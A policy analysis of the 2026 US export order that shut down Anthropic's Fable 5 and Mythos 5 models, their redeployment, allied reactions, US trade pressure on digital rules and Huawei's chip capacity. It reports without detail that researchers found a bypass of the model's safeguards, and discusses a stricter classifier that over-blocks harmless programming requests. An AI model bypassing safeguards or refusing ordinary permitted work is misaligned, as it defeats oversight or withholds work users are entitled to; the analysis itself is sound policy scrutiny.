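In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the company shut both down worldwide. When the general-purpose model came back less than three weeks later, it blocked more requests than before. Export controls had changed how the model behaved in every country that used it, but the government had put pressure on an American company rather than a client state.

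### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

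Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models before release but did not require them to.

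At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to provide it to any foreign person, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that night.

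The stated concern was that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | The public, worldwide | A small number of approved partners |
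| June 12 | First Commerce letter | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Second letter eases the order | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the order | No customers until the next day | Approved US institutions |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide, with a stricter safeguard | Approved US institutions, with foreign partners still waiting |

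Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the partial release on June 26 covered major companies and government agencies. It also let foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic use Mythos 5 again.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern specific customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

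The order relied on two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second is a rule that lets the department require a license when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such users, but notes that the department had not previously used the rule to require a license for every country and every purpose.

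The government can issue a letter like this quickly and doesn't have to make it public. This one threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order.

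### Is using a model an export?

If Anthropic sent its model weights abroad, that would probably count as an export. Using Fable 5 is different because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The Commerce Department's earlier opinions favor Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. Even the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights, did not restrict use of models over the internet. A bill before Congress in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

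For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether letting someone use a model releases the technology inside it, by comparing models with ordinary software. Giving a foreign national a program's source code, which people can read, can be a deemed export, but giving them only the version that a computer runs is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the mere chance that a user could copy a model's abilities shouldn't turn access into an export.

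The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory that collected enough answers from Fable 5 could reproduce some of its abilities without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of distilling its models.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the order's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled product. This would avoid the question of whether anything is released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But as the Harvard Law Review notes, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention individual answers.

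On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids some of this difficulty because it restricts chip shipments to data centers and doesn't treat each use of a model as an export.

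### What Anthropic added

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. This margin for error means a user who gets past a classifier in a minor way still doesn't reach the most dangerous abilities.

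Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon report and says it blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the change would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small error rate affects many ordinary users. Suppose programmers in Corvania, the invented country from earlier, send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If a classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests but also blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones, it stops about 20,000 harmless requests, or more than 200 for each harmful one. Blocking them may be justified if it prevents a serious attack, but Corvania's programmers are affected whether or not their government agrees.

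The only government body that Anthropic names as having tested the new safeguards is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic doesn't mention any foreign evaluator, not even the UK institute that had helped test the original version. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account of CAISI's view, it is awkward for the government, because the department had thought the old safeguards too risky to leave in use.

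The classifier may not have been the only condition for lifting the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the order listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

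Anthropic also promised to give US agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. These promises are close to a safety standard, because they would let outsiders look for dangerous abilities before a model's release. But Anthropic offered no similar role to the governments of its foreign customers.

### Whose choices changed

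The evidence of leverage over Anthropic is good. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards and made its new commitments. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway, but probably not so quickly.

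The concession was small compared with the loss. A stricter classifier would annoy some programmers but bring back the lost business. Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from paying customers while preparing to sell shares to the public, and the order barred many of its own researchers from using the models they had built.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this limit, and no export order is known to have required it. The executive order had already encouraged this kind of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was reacting to what had happened to Anthropic.

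None of this required a client state to pass a law, test a model or sign an agreement. A programmer in Nairobi who opened Fable 5 on July 1 found a more cautious model than the one launched on June 9, and Kenya's government had no part in the change. Kenya may well have benefited, since the safeguard also makes it harder for someone elsewhere to attack Kenyan hospitals, but the US government and Anthropic decided how many harmless requests were worth blocking.

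Spreading safeguards this way reaches far more people than a testing clause in a chip agreement would, because the developer changes one model and every customer gets the new version. It doesn't strengthen anyone else's ability to regulate AI, and the order may have temporarily weakened that ability. By its terms, the order also barred the UK institute's foreign staff from the models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding such institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation countries would need in a shared crisis.

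The order combined a security condition with a safety measure. On paper, it kept American technology away from foreign military intelligence, and American citizens could legally have kept using the unmodified model. But the new classifier also applies to Americans and is meant to prevent harm regardless of who is asking. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export law because it was available. That would explain why the eventual fix matches the order's legal purpose so poorly.

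### What Lutnick meant by "alignment"

When the order ended, Bove wrote in Fortune that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. That sounds as if officials had adjusted the model's values to favor the United States, which would matter a lot to foreign users.

Fox Business quotes Lutnick as saying that the work with Anthropic was meant to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government" and to keep the country ahead in AI. This most naturally means that he wanted government agencies to agree with each other. The disclosed changes concern cybersecurity, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for changes to the models' answers about politics or American policy.

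Lutnick said the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no US law generally required developers to get approval before releasing a model. He had made foreign users' access to the model depend on his department's judgment.

### Allies ask for access

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Andrea Renda, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" about the difference in access. French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and other European politicians called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

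European leaders mostly objected to losing access, not to the idea of safeguards. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely. She also praised US efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, went further, saying Europe was better off without these models because their safeguards were inadequate.

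The immediate harm to Europe was probably small. AI Frontiers argued at the time that most European businesses could use another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. Cyber defense was the main exception. In early June the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but it lost that access within days.

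At the summit, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the order. According to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), delegates raised the idea with Lutnick at the opening dinner, and the partners could be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron led further talks with leaders and AI executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

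If the United States approved a country, that country's government could decide which hospitals, banks and researchers got access, and could attach its own safety rules. If the United States approved companies one by one, a French bank might get the model while French regulators did not. Press reports describe who might qualify but not what partners would have to do in return, so it isn't clear whether the scheme would have included any safety standard.

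The leaders left without announcing a scheme, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* judges the meeting with AI executives inconclusive. Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the G7 did agree to share data and work toward common methods for evaluating AI models. Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks, but in mid-July Bitter still described the trusted-partner program as only a reported initiative.

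After the order ended, foreign organizations no longer needed a license to use Mythos 5, but not all of them had it. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was coordinating with the US government about which foreign partners to add, and a Commission spokesperson said the next day that the EU was still seeking access. The US government therefore kept some influence over who got the model.

Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted strategic partners to help set the standards for controlling these models "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The United States didn't move far in that direction over the summer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August the White House had a framework for cooperating with developers before they release models, but did not plan to publish it.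 Without access to the framework, allies can't easily meet its standards or help write them. It is unclear whether the trusted-partner idea went any further by December 2026.

### A safety measure or an arbitrary one?

The case for the order starts with Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities, and officials who heard of a way around them couldn't know at first how serious it was. They could reverse a short shutdown, but not a successful attack on a power grid. Loveless adds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of technology they exist to govern. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe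 releases, though through a transparent process set out in law.

The public evidence suggests that the response was out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic tested several older and less capable models, including an open-weight one, and found that they could do what the Amazon report described. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the order within two days. The order took the models away from people who were using them to repair software, while attackers could turn to other models.

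Anthropic has since proposed scoring how serious a bypass is by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are helping to draft the standard. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would get a low score for added ability because weaker models could do the same things. Since Anthropic is the accused company, its own scoring system can't settle whether the government was right, but if a scale were published, developers would at least know in advance what might lead to a shutdown.

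The government's history with Anthropic also made its motives look doubtful. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists this feud as one of three competing explanations for the order. Another is that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecom company without White House permission. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September Lutnick declared Anthropic "back on the right side" with the administration. That sounds more like a comment on a relationship than on a security risk, but he said it months after the order, and it doesn't prove why he issued the order.

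Officials were probably sincere in their worry about safeguards, since they worked with Anthropic on a technical fix and lifted the order once it was ready. But the order was far too broad. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States resorts to blunt measures because it has no trusted, standard process for assessing such risks and no proportionate responses. Officials could have demanded a fix by a deadline and temporarily limited the riskiest uses, which might have produced the same classifier without cutting off every user in the world.

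Foreign governments have to plan for another such order, whatever the motive for this one. Froman predicts that some countries will choose AI they control even if it is worse. A few companies have already tried to profit from that demand. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, and a group of British companies announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model. Chinese developers of open-weight models also stood to gain. The European Commission was already working on computing infrastructure and laws to reduce dependence on American technology before Lutnick sent his letter, and the order made those plans more urgent.

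Allies also kept working with the United States. In late June, with Fable 5 still offline, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has an interest in that prediction because it sells alternatives to American models, but the EU was already doing both.

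## Trade threats and export packages aimed at partners' technology rules

On August 25, 2025, President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American companies. He doesn't appear to have carried out the threat. The United States has had more success with trade agreements, in which partners have made promises about digital taxes and export controls. Little of this pressure has concerned AI safety.

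### A threat to restrict chips

In a social media post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*, Trump warned "all Countries with Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" that he would impose "substantial additional Tariffs" on their exports and restrict sales of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless they removed these measures, but he set no deadline.

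The post named digital services taxes, "digital services legislation" and "digital markets regulations". The taxes fall on the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users, for example through advertising. The other two closely match the names of EU laws. The Digital Services Act makes platforms deal with illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act stops the biggest platforms from using their position against competitors. Associated Press' *Trump vows retaliation against countries with digital rules targeting U.S. tech* (2025) reports that people took the post as a threat against the EU, although Trump named no government. He didn't mention AI, but the phrase "Rules, or Regulations" is broad enough to cover the EU's AI Act.

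The next day, a European Commission spokeswoman said the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Within two weeks the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising services, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Britain kept its 2 percent digital tax. In an early budget vote in October, members of France's National Assembly backed doubling the French tax from 3 to 6 percent.

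The US government then turned to other threats. In December 2025 American trade officials named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in the United States. The government also paused a technology agreement with Britain, partly because of Britain's digital tax, according to press reports. But there is no public sign that it restricted chip exports to any country because of that country's digital taxes or rules.

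The chip license requirements that the United States added for Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries in November 2026 don't look like delayed punishment for digital policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by the risk of diversion. Malaysia was included even though it had promised not to impose discriminatory digital taxes, while Britain and France kept their digital taxes and were left out. Brazil is the most suspicious case, because a US trade investigation opened in July 2025 covered its digital policies.

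Trump may have held back from restricting chip exports because doing so would have hurt American companies too. Four days before his post, the EU had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Blocking those sales to defend Google and Meta would have cost Nvidia a lot of money, so European governments had good reason to doubt the threat.

In June 2025, Canada gave in to a more believable threat and dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The United States made a specific demand and Canada made a change it had resisted, so the case is good evidence of American leverage. But the leverage came from access to the American market, which takes most of Canada's exports, and had nothing to do with chips.

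### Do the rules discriminate?

The administration argues that countries design these taxes and rules to fall mainly on American companies. Britain's tax, for example, applies only to groups with more than £500 million a year in worldwide revenue from digital services and more than £25 million from British users. Most British competitors are too small to owe it. American trade officials investigated several of these taxes between 2019 and 2021 and concluded that they discriminated against American companies. By the time of Trump's post, the EU had designated seven companies as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and six of them were American or had an American parent.

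Critics reply that the thresholds depend on a company's size, not its nationality, and that most of the largest online companies happen to be American. Supporters of the taxes say these companies earn a lot from a country's users while paying little income tax there.

The administration has a fair point about who bears most of the cost, but Trump is wrong that the measures "give a complete pass to China's largest tech companies" (quoted in Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was one of the seven gatekeepers, and the Commission had opened cases against the Chinese shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu.

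The discrimination argument is weaker for AI safety rules. The AI Act's systemic-risk tier depends mainly on how much compute a developer used to train a model, so it can cover French and Chinese models as well as American ones. American companies carry most of the burden because they build most of the models that cross the threshold. That may be a reason to keep compliance costs low, but it doesn't show that Europe wrote the rules to harm American companies.

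### What partners promised in trade agreements

The tariff threats led to a series of deals in 2025. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* describes the October agreement with Malaysia as legally binding. The July framework with Indonesia and the August joint statement with the EU were political commitments.

| | Digital taxes and rules | Export controls | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, October 2025 | No digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies; no required payments by US cloud and social media companies into a Malaysian fund | Align with US export controls and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them | None |
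| Indonesia, July 2025 | Drop tariff categories for digital products; give certainty that companies can send personal data to the US | Cooperate on export controls | None |
| EU, August 2025 | No network usage fees, which websites would pay telecom companies for carrying their traffic | Plan to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones | None |

The EU's concession on digital rules was small. The Commission said the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act were not part of the deal, and Trump's chip threat four days later suggests he wasn't satisfied.

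The EU statement links chip exports to a change in European policy on technology security, not to a safety standard. Under it, the United States will try to make chip exports easier once the EU has requirements to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

Oman Observer's *Trump opens Asia trip with trade deals* reports that Malaysia, Cambodia and Thailand agreed in their deals with the United States to cooperate on export controls, sanctions and critical minerals, and that these commitments could support Trump's broader goal of containing China.

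One clause in the Malaysian agreement could indirectly affect AI safety. It bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer technology or provide source code as a condition of doing business there. A basic testing law would probably be allowed, because evaluators can test a model by sending it requests, without its source code. But the clause might prohibit a law that required developers to give inspectors a copy of a model's weights. Governments usually want such clauses to protect trade secrets, and there is no sign that American negotiators were thinking about model testing.

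The agreement didn't immediately settle Malaysia's choice of suppliers. In September 2026, almost a year after signing it, Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a government AI project, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026).

Malaysia acted faster after the November 2026 chip rule, which threatened countries that tolerate evasion. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) appeared two days after the rule was announced. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that within another week, Malaysia was advising data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist. The timing suggests that the risk of losing chips had more effect than the promise in the trade agreement. But Malaysia had begun requiring permits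 for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025, before either the rule or the agreement. It also had its own reason to stay on good terms with the US, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021.

The license requirement may make future promises harder to obtain. The United States put Malaysia in the group that needs licenses even though Malaysia had agreed to cooperate on export controls. American officials can say that chips were leaking through Malaysia despite the agreement, but another government might still conclude that signing a similar agreement won't protect it.

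The tariff threat has also weakened. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs didn't authorize them. The president can still impose tariffs under other laws, but those laws generally require an investigation or limit the tariffs' size and duration.

### How much pressure reached AI safety rules

The EU's AI Act is the obvious target for anyone trying to weaken AI safety rules abroad. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and criticized foreign governments for tightening rules on American technology companies. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet the act's requirements.

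European companies were lobbying too. In early July more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the act for two years. The Commission refused within days. It published the code of practice on July 10, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, as planned. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

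In November 2025 the Commission partly changed its position and proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. Its stated reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, had also called for a pause by then.

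European lobbying and the missing standards explain this proposal better than American pressure does. The Commission offered a shorter version of what European companies had asked for. It kept the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the US mission had objected to in April. If Washington had driven the change, those duties would have been the most likely to be cut.

American pressure may still have contributed to the delay. The Commission was trying to protect a trade deal, and delaying part of the AI Act was an easy way to look cooperative. American technology companies also lobby in Brussels, often for the same changes as European ones, so nobody can fully separate the two influences. Five days after the Commission proposed the delay, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that the United States could make a deal on steel and aluminum tariffs if Europe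 eased its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. Lutnick openly linked tariffs to regulation, but his offer did not involve chips.

South Korea also kept its AI safety rules. In November 2025 it promised the United States that its digital rules, including those for online platforms, wouldn't discriminate against American companies. Its AI law, which puts binding duties on developers, still took effect in January 2026. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, but Korean companies had also wanted more time, so the delay may not have been a concession to the United States.

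The 2025 technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to work with its counterparts on standards and on measuring models' capabilities. The agreements were nonbinding, and Washington paused the British one in December. They show that the administration was willing to support AI testing abroad, at least among close allies that already had testing institutes.

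The United States pressed hardest on digital taxes, platform rules and export controls. Its pressure on AI safety rules, mainly the campaign against the EU's code of practice, largely failed. It never publicly made chip supplies conditional on changes to the AI Act. Private warnings could have gone further, and a government planning an AI law might have dropped it after reading Trump's post, but either would leave little evidence.

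### Selling the whole AI stack

The United States also tries to shape other countries' AI by making American technology easier to buy. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting "full-stack" AI packages. Baker Botts' *U.S. launches American AI Exports Program* says the goals were to advance American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. The department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 and later renamed it the American SI Exports Program.

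A full-stack package has five layers: computing hardware, data tools, models, security measures and applications. Few companies make all of these, so companies apply in consortia, each led by an "anchor" company. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its cloud system and data tools with AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

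Companies can apply in two ways. A "pre-set" consortium offers the full stack on an ongoing basis and doesn't need a buyer yet, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI technology export proposals being accepted*. If the government approves the package, it goes on a list that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular deal and supplies only the layers the buyer needs. The government began taking on-demand applications on November 30, 2026.

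The first round, for pre-set groups, ran from April to June 2026 and drew 78 applications. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. Selection does not come with export contracts, but the groups get help from American diplomats, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

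The published requirements are mostly about security and American interests:

| Kind of requirement | What the program asks for |
|---|---|
| Security | Measures to protect models and systems; compliance with US export controls, outbound investment rules and policies on end users |
| Foreign policy | A government review of each package against national security and foreign policy goals |
| AI safety | The executive order sets no test for dangerous capabilities |
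| Political neutrality | The executive order sets no requirement |

On the day Trump signed the export order, he also signed one requiring federal agencies to buy only AI models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That order covers the US government's own purchases, not exports. A developer that changes its model to satisfy federal buyers might sell the same version abroad, which would spread the American government's idea of neutrality without any foreign government agreeing to it. But the developer could just as easily sell a separate version to federal agencies.

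When the U.S. Department of Commerce invited proposals, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said the program would help build global AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". He may have meant technical standards, which help products from different companies work together. Using American technical standards would make it easier for a country to buy from other American suppliers, but wouldn't necessarily make its models safer.

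The packages could still give the United States more leverage later, because a country that also rents its cloud service, models and security software from one consortium has much more to lose at once than a country that buys only chips. A country that buys single layers through an on-demand consortium can more easily use other suppliers.

The program also gives Washington influence over American companies. Officials decide which export packages the program includes, so developers that hope to sell abroad have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Officials could use this influence to require safety tests from every company in the program. But the program's published aims are to expand American exports and technological leadership, and faster sales with fewer conditions may serve those aims better.

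### Government clouds in the Philippines and Malaysia

On November 18, 2026, at the end of Trump's visit to the Philippines, the White House announced a set of deals in Southeast Asia (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). They included plans for American companies to help build "sovereign" clouds, which a government controls and uses for its own data. Stan (2026) notes in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the technology items are intentions, negotiations or offers.

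| Plan | What the governments announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine government cloud | The two countries will partner to supply it with US technology through the SI Exports Program | Agreement to cooperate, no contract announced |
| Philippine defense support | $37 million for AI-enabled mission support from an unnamed US company | Contract announced |
| Philippine defense cloud | $63 million to modernize it with US technology providers | Commitment announced, no signed contract described |
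| Malaysian government cloud | A US consortium will build it, according to the White House | No contract announced, consortium unnamed |
| Brunei data center | A project worth nearly $1 billion, using US vendors | Brunei's network company "intends" to award the tender |

The White House valued the deals from the trip at more than $17 billion, but $12 billion of that was an order for Boeing aircraft. The two Philippine defense projects come to $100 million.

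Malaysia describes its sovereign AI cloud more cautiously than the White House does. Its communications regulator spoke only of "potential participation" by American companies, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026). The regulator also said that Malaysia would decide on the cloud's design, procurement and operation, and that the infrastructure and data would stay in the country, under Malaysian law and in Malaysia's possession, custody and control.

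The American offer includes technical assistance, training and $50 million in financing, which the United States intends to provide, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). The financing is about a tenth of the 2 billion ringgit ($486 million) that Malaysia has budgeted for the project. Malaysia had been considering Huawei hardware for it two months earlier, so one purpose of the offer was probably to keep Huawei out. If Malaysia chooses American suppliers, it will be hard to tell how much the $50 million mattered, because the new chip rule arrived in the same week.

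Malaysia wants the cloud partly to protect classified information and personal data from foreign laws. An American operator would make that difficult because it would be subject to US demands for data. Malaysia could buy American equipment and still reduce the risk by running the cloud itself and holding the encryption keys.

The Philippines faces the same problem. In July 2026 it ordered government agencies to store sensitive data locally. Newsbytes.PH's *New EO sets gov’t data residency rules* (2026) quotes lawyer Russell Stanley Geronimo warning that the order doesn't necessarily protect data held by American cloud companies from foreign disclosure demands.

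The published descriptions of these clouds don't mention AI safety tests. The two governments can still add some, because neither has announced a contract for its government cloud. Malaysia says it will control procurement, so it could require bidders to show how their models perform in tests for dangerous capabilities, or to give the government's evaluators access to the models before officials start using them.

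## Chinese hardware and open-weight models as another source of supply

Malaysia could consider Huawei for its national AI project because China also exports AI technology. But Chinese companies have few advanced chips to spare, while anyone can download some of their best models for free. A client state that rejects American terms can therefore replace American models much more easily than American chips.

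### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates production in 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined performance, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average performance per chip, in H100 equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, that figure would reach only 6 percent. Huawei's output for the year has the computing power of about 226,000 average Nvidia chips, while the United States has agreed to license up to 300,000 chips for Qatar alone through 2028.

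The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. US export controls also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so the United States has some control over how much its main competitor can sell.

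Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. A chip running a model has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word, so memory speed often matters more than computing performance. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's 950DT chip costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing performance per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably widens its lead in practice.

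Foreign buyers of Chinese chips also have to compete with Chinese buyers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed some sales. This pushed them toward Chinese chips, which leaves fewer for export.

### Looking for a foreign buyer

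By late August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company planned to launch the chips in South Korea in the fourth quarter. Its plans for Latin America were at an earlier stage, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

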